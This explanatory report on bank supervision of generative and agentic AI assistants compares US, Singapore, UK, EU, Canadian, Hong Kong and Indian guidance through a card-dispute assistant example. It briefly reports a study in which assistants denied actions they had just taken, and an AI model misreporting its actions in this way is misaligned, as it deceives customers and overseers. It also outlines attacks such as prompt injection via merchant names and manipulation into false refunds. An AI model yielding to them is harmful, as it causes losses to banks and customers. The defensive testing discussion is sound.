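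An American Banker opinion article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests generative AI, and who challenges the results. That seems likely, but the consequences of a poor answer may be milder than before. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

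The agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information, a public call for comments, on model risk management, especially banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had not done so by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since. In early November, the OCC noted in its examiner framework that the April principles still excluded generative and agentic systems. The request would not change banks' duties, because the agencies would still have to read the comments, decide what they wanted from banks and publish it.

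### The OCC's examiner framework

The framework of 4 November partly fills the gap. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April principles cover other systems. It lists customer service and payments among the uses that examiners may look at. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, which it calls SI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

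The OCC does not want examiners to treat SI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much SI risk they will accept. Examiners instead consider how SI adds to risks that the bank already manages. For example, a false dispute that an assistant opens is still an operational loss, and a missed deadline for investigating an error is still a compliance failure.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Two of the components each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are examples for a card-dispute assistant, not the OCC's wording.

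| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which disputes may the assistant open, and when must it hand over to staff? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could it cost the bank or a customer? |
| Control | Human approval or monitoring; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | What stops it from opening a dispute on someone else's payment? |
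| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human approval or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for it, and what figures do they see? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How quickly can staff switch it off, and what do customers use instead? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the limits work? |

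Several of the components concern hostile users. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its *attack surface*, the places where an attacker can try to get in. On this view, giving the assistant a new tool is a security decision even if the language model stays the same. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Rare events matter because a successful attack may be one conversation in 100,000. The resilience component may also extend to outside AI agents that use the bank's channels. For instance, a customer's agent could report a disputed payment by chatting with the bank's assistant, and a fraudster could use an agent to try hundreds of stories.

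Some of the 2011 ideas also reappear, with less force. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative systems, but a bank may adapt them to how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it depends on a supplier. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask about independent challenge, even though the April guidance does not apply to the assistant.

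How closely people should supervise the system may depend on how much autonomy it has, how many actions it takes, how serious their consequences are and whether the bank can reverse them. A high volume can make it impractical for employees to approve every action. If an assistant opens 2,000 disputes a day and an employee needs two minutes to approve each one, the approvals take about 67 hours, or a day's work for roughly nine people. A bank might require approval only for large or unusual disputes and have an employee monitor the rest and stop them if necessary.

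### Risk tiers and testing

The framework defines risk tiers and includes a method for sorting uses of SI into them. The OCC labels both the definitions and the method "illustrative", so a bank can keep its own scale. A bank may consider how much decision-making it hands to the system and how closely people oversee it, as well as the potential consequences. Morrison Foerster lists other possible factors, including the sensitivity of the data, the effect on customers and how well the bank can explain the system's output.

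On these factors, an assistant that answers questions would usually rank lowest and one that takes actions highest, though the ranking depends on the action. A bank might sensibly put tighter controls on the assistant's power to read transactions than on its power to dispute them, because staff can close a false dispute but can't undo the exposure of a transaction history to a stranger. Rating each permission separately would show this difference, which a single rating for the chatbot would hide.

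How broad, rigorous, frequent and independent testing should be may also depend on how material the use is, according to Morrison Foerster. A bank could infer that people outside the team that built an assistant should test it if it can act on accounts. But the framework is not binding, so an examiner cannot treat the lack of a red-team test as a breach.

Even so, Schroeder (2026) noted in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. That habit is in some tension with the OCC's disclaimer. If enough banks build their files around the sixteen components, examiners may come to regard a file without them as unusual, and the list would then work as an informal expectation. The OCC also plans to update the framework regularly, so a fixed template copied from its headings may go out of date.

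Newsroom America reports that examiners should adjust their questions to a small bank's size and complexity. This matters because many small banks buy a finished assistant and employ nobody who could test a language model in depth. Such a bank can still control what the assistant may do, for example by not connecting it to customer accounts.

### What examiners and other authorities ask for

Because examinations are confidential, press reports are the main public evidence of what examiners ask. Schroeder reports that US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced AI models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them. These questions apply well to conversational assistants, but Schroeder links them to general worries about cybersecurity and financial stability. The report does not show that examiners have asked banks for attack success rates or records of adversarial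 tests on assistants.

The OCC's published concerns have also centred on criminals who use AI. In its May 2026 risk report, the agency warned that AI can help people commit fraud and can increase the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks on banks' computers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agency also recognised that banks can use AI to defend themselves. But a customer can talk an assistant into a refund without using AI, and the usual defences against computer intrusion would not necessarily detect this.

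State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, September 2026). The share is high because most small banks have state charters; the four largest US banks are national banks under the OCC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the states' umbrella group, has published a guide to the questions examiners may ask about AI, the documents they may request and the risk tiers they may use. The guide also covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

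The states' decision to cover generative AI is notable because the federal guidance on models has little bearing on a typical state bank. Such a bank has less than $30 billion in assets, and if it had an assistant, the assistant would probably use generative AI. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November the states were moving AI oversight into routine supervision of banks and other financial companies. Banks gained clearer expectations about how to document their use of AI. A state bank also has a federal supervisor, so two sets of examiners may ask about the same assistant. One file organised by what the assistant can do should serve both.

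In February 2026, the Treasury Department released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general AI framework to financial firms. Although the OCC is a bureau of the Treasury, the framework is not an OCC requirement. NIST's 2024 companion to its own framework, which covers generative AI, is more specific about adversarial testing. In it, NIST suggests that organisations use red-teaming to check how well a system resists attacks such as prompt injection. Banks can cite this suggestion as a recognised basis for their test plans, but they do not have to follow it.

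### A file for the card-dispute assistant

Suppose a national bank lets its assistant open debit-card disputes for logged-in customers. When the disputed payment is $25 or less, software credits the customer at once, up to three times a month. Employees handle everything else. The bank expects an examination next spring.

The first document to write is a short statement of what the assistant may do. For example, the assistant might be allowed to read 90 days of the customer's own card payments and open a dispute on any of them, but not to decide the dispute, change contact details or see another customer's records. The statement should also list when the assistant hands the conversation to an employee, such as when a customer reports a stolen card. If the bank can't state these limits in about a page, its engineers have probably never settled them.

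The bank then estimates the worst plausible loss. One dishonest customer can obtain at most 3 × $25 = $75 a month in automatic credits, but if a successful script spreads online and fraudsters use it on 2,000 accounts, the cost reaches $150,000 a month. The bank can take a credit back if it finds no error, but only if there is still money in the account. It could also limit automatic credits across the whole bank to, say, $5,000 a day. That would cap the loss over a 30-day month at $150,000 even if the script spread to 20,000 accounts, and an alarm at half the limit would give staff time to act. The estimate should also include harm to honest customers, such as when the assistant wrongly tells someone that they can't dispute a payment.

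The file should then include evidence that the limits work. Some limits are ordinary code and easy to test. An engineer can bypass the language model and confirm that the dispute tool rejects a payment from another customer's account and a request for a fourth automatic credit in the same month. The tool should pass these tests every time, and the bank can rerun them after each change to the software.

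Testing the conversation is harder. The bank needs trials with customers who lie about a payment, who return to the subject after a refusal, or whose card statements contain instructions disguised as a merchant's name. It also needs trials with honest customers who have real errors, because otherwise an assistant that refused everyone would get a perfect score. The agents that Pai and Xian tested handled fewer than half of such false claims safely, so the bank can expect some failures. A file that records these failures and their fixes will be more believable than one that reports none. Testers should judge each trial from the dispute system's log as well as the chat, because Huyut found assistants that denied actions they had just taken.

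Once the assistant is in use, a bank can use disputes for outcomes analysis much like that in SR 11-7, because employees eventually decide whether many of the claims were justified. Suppose they reject 60 of 500 disputes that the assistant opened (12%) and 40 of 500 similar disputes that call-centre staff opened (8%). The difference is about 2.1 times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The assistant may be too easy to persuade, or dishonest customers may prefer to use chat. Reading a sample of the 60 conversations would help distinguish between these explanations. However, the comparison would miss fraud that also deceived employees, and it would not cover small credits that nobody reviews.

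The bank should keep a dated record of changes to the model, standing instructions, tools and filters, and of the tests it repeated after each change, because an update can invalidate earlier test results. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the bank should record how it would find out. It should also keep the supplier's test reports on file, though these cannot cover a dispute tool the supplier has never seen.

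The bank also needs a way to stop the assistant from opening disputes without closing the whole service. The file should name the people who can do this at night or on weekends and include the result of a practice run, such as how many minutes staff took to disable the tool. Customers must still be able to report errors while this function is off, because the bank still has a duty to investigate. The chat could pass each error to an employee with the time the customer first reported it.

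Someone who did not build the assistant and had the authority to delay its launch should have reviewed all this beforehand. An examiner will learn more from the reviewer's objections and the bank's replies than from a signature. If the reviewer asked for a lower refund limit and the business refused, the file should include the reason and the name of the executive who accepted the risk.

Only part of this file is compulsory. Regulation E requires the bank to keep evidence of its compliance for at least two years, which would include when a customer reported an error, what the bank found and when it told the customer. No federal banking rule specifically requires the worst-case estimate, the practice run or red-team results for the assistant. They are worth having because there is no detailed standard, so the bank will have to persuade the examiner that its controls suit the risk. For a community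 bank whose assistant only answers questions about opening hours and fees, a few pages would probably be enough. The most useful would be proof that the assistant is not connected to customer accounts.

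## Meeting supervisors' AI guidance outside the United States

Outside the United States, Singapore's guidance fits bank assistants best. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines that cover generative AI and agents, which the US agencies had left out of their April guidance on models. Singapore's banks have until October 2028 to meet the parts on testing. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's older guidance defines a model broadly enough to include an assistant. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties rarely apply to a customer-service assistant. A committee of India's central bank calls for red-teaming most plainly, but its report is not binding.

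### Singapore's guidelines for all AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Like other MAS guidelines, they do not bind banks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) mainly expects banks to oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The board and senior management are responsible for this oversight, including setting how much AI risk the bank will accept, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk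 management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. A bank also remains accountable for AI that another company develops or operates for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a bank uses another company's assistant and it shows one customer's transactions to another, MAS will expect the bank to explain.

The draft that MAS published for consultation in November 2025 is more detailed. MAS may have changed some of its wording since, so a bank should check each point against the October text.

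In the draft, MAS distinguished between models, systems and use cases, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A *model* turns input data into outputs such as estimates or decisions. A *system* can combine one or more models with other machine-based components, and a *use case* is the real-world setting where the bank uses them. Tools that only follow predefined rules did not count as AI.

In an assistant that opens card disputes, the model is the language model, the system is the whole assistant, including its search and tools, and the use case is letting customers dispute payments. The cap on automatic refunds is a fixed rule and would not be AI by itself, but it can be assessed together with the model because it is part of the system. The April guidance in the US, by contrast, covers some parts of such an assistant and excludes others.

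### Listing the assistant and rating its risk

Under the draft, a bank that builds AI into its business processes would keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of its AI. It would also assess the *risk materiality* of each entry, meaning how much harm the AI could do given how the bank uses it.

It's hard to decide what counts as one entry in an inventory. Suppose a bank's assistant passes customers between three agents, one each for cards, loans and disputes, and all three run on the same language model. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, asked MAS whether a bank would have to list such agents separately. It warned that listing them separately could make the inventory unmanageable, and proposed a full record for higher-risk uses and a short one for the rest (ASIFMA, 2026).

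For assistants, separate entries are probably worthwhile whenever the agents have different permissions, for instance if the loans agent only explains interest rates while the disputes agent can credit an account. If the agents shared one entry, nobody would have a reason to reopen the assessment when an engineer gave the loans agent a new tool.

MAS proposed that the assessment cover at least the AI's impact, its complexity, and how far the bank relies on it. The bank would rate the risk first as if it had no controls (*inherent* risk) and then with its controls in place (*residual* risk).

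The residual rating is only as reliable as the evidence that the controls work. Suppose fraudsters could get S$200,000 a month in false refunds from an assistant with no controls, and the bank adds a filter that it believes stops 90% of attempts. If losses fall in proportion, S$20,000 a month remains. If a red team then gets past the filter in 40% of its attempts, the better estimate is S$80,000, and the residual rating should probably go up. If the bank also capped all automatic refunds at S$15,000 a month, this loss could not exceed that amount, however poorly the filter worked. Without a limit like this, a bank can't defend a low residual rating unless it has red-team results, so it could have good reason to commission the tests even without an explicit instruction from MAS.

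ASIFMA objected to using complexity as one of the main measures of risk. Most of its members thought that a simple model that affects clients could be high-risk and a complicated internal tool low-risk, and that treating every agent as "complex" would make the measure less useful. The OCC made much the same point about simple agents that can start transactions. ASIFMA represents firms that would have to do the extra work, but it is mostly right on this point. Complexity is a poor guide to how bad a failure would be, but a better guide to how much testing a bank needs before it can trust its own estimate. A bank can work out every possible outcome of a short list of rules in advance, but it can only sample the behaviour of a language model.

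### Life-cycle controls and hostile users

The draft had twelve areas of control, running from the choice of data to the retirement of the system. Some, such as fairness, matter more for lending models than for an assistant that explains fees. Several others apply directly to an assistant under attack:

- **Evaluation and testing.** The bank tests in proportion to the assessed risk and adds guardrails where it finds weaknesses.
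- **Pre-deployment reviews.** Independent reviewers examine the AI before launch, and the bank also carries out a technology and security review.
- **Monitoring.** The bank keeps watching all deployed AI, including AI from suppliers, and periodically reviews the combined risk.
- **Change management.** The bank controls changes to deployed AI, which for an assistant would include a new version of the language model.
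- **Human oversight.** The bank decides where people need to intervene and regularly reviews whether that works.

Techgoondu (2025) reported that MAS also listed prompt injection among the risks of generative AI, along with *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from. Because MAS names this risk and calls for testing in proportion to risk, a bank would find it hard to justify launching an assistant that can take actions if nobody has tried to attack it. This guidance doesn't specify how many attacks to try, who should carry them out or what success rate would be acceptable.

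MAS had already written about adversarial tests in December 2024, in a review of how banks manage the risks of AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* summarises the testing covered in that review, including stress tests and "adversarial simulations" to check that models were resilient and fair. These were observations on practice, not requirements that a bank could breach.

The draft left much open to interpretation. In its response, ASIFMA asked whether "stress testing" meant checking that the system could handle heavy traffic or finding out how it behaves when given unusual prompts. An assistant could pass the first test by answering 50,000 ordinary questions in an hour, yet fail the second by giving a refund to anyone who asks three times. A bank that reports a successful stress test should say which kind it ran.

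MAS also wanted banks to perform "compensatory testing" when a supplier discloses too little about its AI. ASIFMA asked what counts as inadequate disclosure, particularly for commercial and open-source models. Hardly any supplier of a large language model tells its customers everything about the training data, so a strict reading would require compensatory testing for almost every assistant. That may not be a bad result. Although a bank can't reconstruct the training data, it can attack the finished assistant in tests, and it would learn more about the risk to its customers that way than from a list of the websites used in training.

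ASIFMA also doubted that a "kill switch", which disables a system immediately, is feasible for every design. It asked when slower or partial controls would be enough, such as limiting the number of requests or switching off one function. For a dispute assistant, switching off only the refund tool is usually better than disabling the whole system.

ASIFMA's request on pilots is less convincing. It wanted banks to be allowed to deploy AI after a small pilot, before evaluation and testing were complete. This would carry little risk for a tool that helps staff find documents. With an assistant that can take actions, a small pilot limits how many honest customers a mistake can reach, but a fraudster needs only one account in the pilot to learn a trick that will work after the full launch.

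### The two start dates

MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition period. ASIFMA did not object to this, provided MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it also asked for an extended or phased timetable. The final timetable has two stages. Tan reports that banks should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life-cycle controls and capabilities.

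If the final sections follow the structure of the draft, MAS will expect a bank to have listed its assistant in its inventory and rated its risk by October 2027, but will not expect the tests and reviews that match that rating until a year later. It would be odd to rate an assistant as highly material in the first year and wait until the second to test it. MAS's binding notices on technology risk apply throughout, and the timetable would be little defence for a bank that loses money through an untested assistant in early 2028.

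The gap also matters because assistants change quickly. A bank that validates its assistant in 2026 will probably be running a different language model by October 2028. It would be better off building tests it can repeat on each new model than preparing one large report for the deadline.

MAS also plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents. Its expectations for assistants that take actions may therefore become more specific before the second stage begins.

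### Singapore's industry papers and the proposal for agents

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two practical publications that banks in Singapore can use. On 20 March 2026, MAS released an AI Risk Management Toolkit from Project MindForge, its project with the industry. Four days later, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking.

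A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed the toolkit. It contains a handbook on putting a risk management framework into practice, with case studies from participating firms. The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. The consortium also wrote a shorter handbook for executives to accompany the proposed Guidelines, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

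These publications can save a bank a lot of work, especially a small one with no AI specialists. Their limitation is that firms supervised by MAS wrote them before MAS settled the final Guidelines. A bank that follows the toolkit has a good argument that its approach is normal for the industry, but it still has to show that its controls suit its own assistant.

The third document, a framework MAS proposed in July 2026 called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), deals with what an agent does after launch. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers how a bank authorises an agent's actions, when a person has to step in, and what the bank records when the agent makes a consequential decision. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reports that agents in areas such as wealth management and client engagement could face more safety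 checks before they carry out a task.

Suppose a caller asks an assistant to change the phone number that receives security codes. The language model classifies the caller as genuine and requests the change. A runtime check in separate software could then look up whether the caller has passed a second login step and whether someone has reset the password that day. If the caller hasn't passed that step, or the password has been reset, the software holds the request for an employee. It also records the request, the evidence and the decision. Such a record would have exposed the assistants in Huyut's study that processed a loan withdrawal and then denied it in the chat.

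Unlike testing before launch, a runtime check of this kind can stop an attack that no tester thought of. It works best when it uses facts that the attacker can't influence through the conversation. It would help much less against money mules, who may well be the real account holders. Catching them would require separate evidence, such as a pattern of money arriving and leaving within minutes.

SAFR remains a possible approach, not a standard. A new Future of Finance Institute is to develop good practices for deploying agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). On 18 November, MAS's chairman announced three national AI missions for financial services, including safe transactions by agents (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

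### The United Kingdom's broad definition of a model

The PRA's main document on AI is SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk management that took effect on 17 May 2024. The PRA has no separate AI guidelines like Singapore's. SS1/23 applies to UK banks, mostly larger ones, that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It doesn't apply to a smaller bank that uses the standard formulas, even if that bank deploys an advanced AI assistant.

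The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. Both the input and the output can be qualitative. A language model performs statistical calculations on text to produce more text, so it fits this definition fairly well. It was less clear whether the 2011 US guidance covered language models.

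How SS1/23 applies to the other parts of the assistant is a little less clear. A rule that caps refunds at £25 is not a model, but the PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. A long set of rules for deciding which disputes qualify for an automatic refund could be one such method.

SS1/23's five principles cover how a bank identifies and classifies its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage when they perform badly. A bank would first assign the assistant to a tier based on its materiality and complexity. For newer technologies, the PRA suggests considering how well people can interpret the model and whether it uses unstructured data. An assistant would count as complex by both measures.

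A named senior manager is responsible for the overall framework. If the bank uses a vendor's language model, the PRA still expects it to validate its own use of the product and check the results against its own outcomes. The last principle is perhaps the most useful for an assistant. If validators find that the assistant accepts too many false disputes, the bank can restrict it to collecting the details and have employees open the cases, without withdrawing the service.

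SS1/23 does not mention red-teaming. The nearest equivalent is its expectation that banks test models under a range of conditions, including unusual ones. An unusual condition for a capital model might be a 30% fall in house prices, and for an assistant it could reasonably be a customer who lies. A validation team trained on credit models may not think to test for a lying customer. SS1/23 is not a rule, so failing to follow it is not in itself a breach. But the PRA's binding rules require effective risk management, and a bank that has not validated an important model might struggle to show that it complies.

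The Bank of England and the PRA made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened and recommended stress tests specific to AI. Those tests would examine how firms cope with a market shock that AI causes or worsens, so they would provide very little evidence about whether a persistent customer can persuade an assistant to give a refund.

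### When the EU's AI Act applies to a bank assistant

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, sorts systems mainly by their purpose. Its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and it lists the purposes that make a system high-risk. The most important one for banks is assessing an individual's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score. This category excludes systems that detect financial fraud and systems that assess companies.

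An assistant that explains fees, shows transactions or opens card disputes does none of this, so it usually isn't high-risk. This is a weakness for security, because an assistant that can send €5,000 to a stranger may fall outside the high-risk rules, while a model that helps decide on a €500 loan falls within them. The lawmakers were concerned with people losing access to something important because of an AI system more than with fraud against the bank or its customers. The Act's separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system does apply to ordinary assistants.

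The boundary is easy to cross as a bank adds features. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for a €10,000 loan:

| What the assistant does | Is it likely to be high-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Explains the interest rate and the documents required | No |
| Copies the applicant's answers into a form for the bank's credit system | Probably not, because this is a narrow procedural task |
| Reads six months of transactions and estimates whether the customer can repay | Yes |
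| Rejects the application because of that estimate | Yes |

The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, so the second row probably qualifies. The exemption never applies if the system *profiles* people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. The third assistant does this, so it doesn't qualify even if an employee makes the final decision.

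A bank may also take on high-risk duties if it adds a feature to its phone assistant that detects anger in a caller's voice, even if this looks like a small improvement in service. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, and a voice can be biometric data. Inferring anger from typed words would not have the same effect.

A bank's duties depend on its role. The *provider*, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, has most of the duties, and a *deployer*, which uses the system, has fewer. But a company that gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose becomes the provider. If a bank rents an ordinary assistant and instructs it to judge loan applications, the bank takes on the provider's duties, because the software company never intended that use.

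The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and secure. The systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The Act's examples include data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must also identify the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and test the system against measures they have defined in advance.

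The Act does not require banks to hire a red team for these systems, though it does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing. A bank would still struggle to show that a conversational credit assistant resists attacks without testing it against simulated ones. It is less clear how the security duty applies to a loan applicant who invents an income, since the applicant is allowed to use the chat. The duty on foreseeable misuse covers that case better, because loan applicants have long exaggerated their income.

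Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a credit assistant in November 2027 to avoid the duties may not avoid them for long, because replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

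### How the AI Act fits with EU banking rules

Banks worried they would have to do the same work twice. In 2025, the EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although banks and supervisors would need to do some work to fit the two sets of rules together.

The Act already removes some of the duplication. A bank that provides a high-risk system can meet much of the duty to have a quality management system by following the internal governance rules in financial law. It must still manage the system's risks, monitor it after launch and report serious incidents under the Act. National bank supervisors will normally enforce the high-risk duties for systems connected with financial services, so a bank should not have to explain its credit model to an unfamiliar regulator.

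The ECB supervises the soundness of large banks. It does not enforce the AI Act, but national authorities must send it any findings that matter for its work. It can ask about a conversational assistant as part of its general supervision of a bank's risks. Its guide on internal models, which it expanded in July 2025 to cover machine learning, has little bearing on assistants because it concerns the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements.

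In the EU, a typical service assistant is subject to rules on data, payments, consumer protection and computer security, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The requirements for high-risk systems under the AI Act and those for capital models do not apply to it.

### Canada, Hong Kong and India

Canada covers AI in a single guideline on model risk, an approach the US agencies abandoned. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so it covers language models. Banks are to keep an inventory of their models, give each one a risk rating, and match the depth of their reviews to that rating throughout the model's life. The guideline contains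 no specific request for red-team tests and, like SS1/23, leaves banks to work out that validating an assistant requires them.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's central bank and bank supervisor, issued a circular on consumer protection and generative AI on 19 August 2024. It expects banks to keep a person in the loop during the early stage of any customer-facing use, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. It also expects them to let customers opt out of generative AI where practicable, or at least let them request a review of the AI's decisions.

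Taken literally, the first expectation would require a bank with 10,000 chats a day and six replies in each to have employees approve 60,000 replies a day. At ten seconds per reply, that would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Ten seconds is also too short to check anything difficult. A bank might instead let the assistant draft replies for its call-centre staff, or reserve human approval for decisions that affect a customer's money. Adversarial testing is not among the circular's expectations, and an employee who reads one plausible reply at a time may not notice a trick that unfolds over several.

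India's FREE-AI report (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence) is the most explicit about red-teaming. A committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published it in August 2025 with 26 recommendations. The committee recommended structured red-teaming throughout the life of an AI system, more often and more thoroughly where the risk is higher. It also suggested that financial firms run extra rounds when something changes, such as the threats a system faces.

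That last idea suits assistants, since their models can change at any time. But these are a committee's recommendations to the Reserve Bank and the industry, and banks do not have to follow them unless the Reserve Bank turns them into directions.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it cover generative AI? | Does it ask for adversarial testing? | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
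| Singapore: MAS Guidelines | No, but neglect can worsen MAS's risk assessment of the bank | Yes, including agents | Testing in proportion to risk; the draft named prompt injection as a risk | 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems; 7 October 2028 for life-cycle controls and capabilities |
| Singapore: SAFR | No, it is a proposal | Yes, for agents | Its focus is on checks while the agent is running | None; proposed in July 2026 |
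| UK: SS1/23 | No, but the PRA has binding rules on risk management | Yes, through its broad definition of a model | Not by name | 17 May 2024 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Only for listed purposes, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness | Not by name, but systems must resist attack | 2 December 2027 |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | No | Yes, as an AI method | Not by name | 1 May 2027 |
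| Hong Kong: circular on generative AI | No, but it sets out what the supervisor expects | Yes, in dealings with customers | No | 19 August 2024 |
| India: FREE-AI report | No, it is a committee's advice | Yes | Yes, throughout the system's life | None; published in August 2025 |

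## Buying a model and overseeing its supplier

A bank that uses a supplier's assistant is still responsible for what the assistant does, but it may be unable to inspect the language model or prevent changes to it, and may need the supplier's permission even to attack it in tests. US supervisors give non-binding advice on managing suppliers and have proposed loosening it. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks' contracts to include certain rights, such as the right to audit suppliers of important services. Neither the US advice nor DORA gives a bank an explicit right to red-team a supplied assistant's conversation, so the bank has to negotiate one.

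### From the bank to the cloud

Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), which reports on the Bank of England and FCA survey. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. For suppliers' systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

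Suppose a bank rents its card-dispute assistant from a chatbot vendor. The vendor rents the language model from a developer, and the model runs on a cloud company's computers. A typical division of control would be:

| Company | What it can see | What it can test | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | Its own account records, and the chats if the vendor supplies them | The finished assistant, if the contracts allow it | Refund limits, tool permissions and its own documents |
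| Chatbot vendor | Chats, standing instructions and tool requests | Its software together with the model | Standing instructions, filters and the choice of model |
| Model developer | Sometimes the text sent to the model, depending on the contract | The model, without the bank's tools | The model itself and its built-in safeguards |
| Cloud host | Mainly traffic and computing load | Its own computers and network | Hardware, location and capacity |

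If a fraudster persuades a bank's AI assistant to issue a refund, the bank can see the refund and the vendor can see the model's earlier input, but only the developer can retrain the model to resist such manipulation better. The bank usually has a contract only with the vendor, so any right it needs against the developer must come through the vendor's contract with the developer.

Banks may struggle to get such rights. US banking and fintech trade groups warned in May that banks may have limited contractual leverage over cloud providers and AI developers and limited visibility into them, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026). The market is also fairly concentrated. In the 2024 edition of the UK survey, the Bank of England found that the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model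 providers that firms reported.

A bank can rely on fewer suppliers by running an openly available model on its own computers. The model then changes only when the bank changes it, and testers can attack it without the developer's permission. But the bank takes over the vendor's work, which is unrealistic for many small banks.

### The US guidance, stage by stage

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC published their current guidance on suppliers in the Federal Register (2023). They state that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibilities. *Agencies Issue Final Guidance on Third-Party Risk Management* (OCC, 2023) lists five stages of the relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination.

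In *planning*, the bank considers the risks before it commits. For the dispute assistant, the most important decision is probably which controls to keep in-house. If the bank's software enforces the refund limit, it caps the loss from a vendor's mistake. The bank needs much stronger evidence about the vendor if it relies on the vendor's software to enforce the limit.

*Due diligence* means checking that the supplier can do the job safely and legally, which includes reviewing its finances, security and reliance on subcontractors. A bank buying an assistant should also ask which model it uses, how often the model changes and how the current version performed under attack. If a supplier won't answer, the agencies suggest the bank look for other information, add controls or consider another supplier. For instance, the bank could run its own trial with invented customers before signing.

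The agencies list topics that a bank may want to cover in the *contract*, such as performance measures, audit rights, subcontracting, ownership of data and grounds for termination. They recognise that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get a term it wants. The bank should then work out what risk the missing term creates and decide whether it can accept that risk. For example, a bank whose vendor refuses to give notice of model changes might still buy the assistant, but use it only to answer questions.

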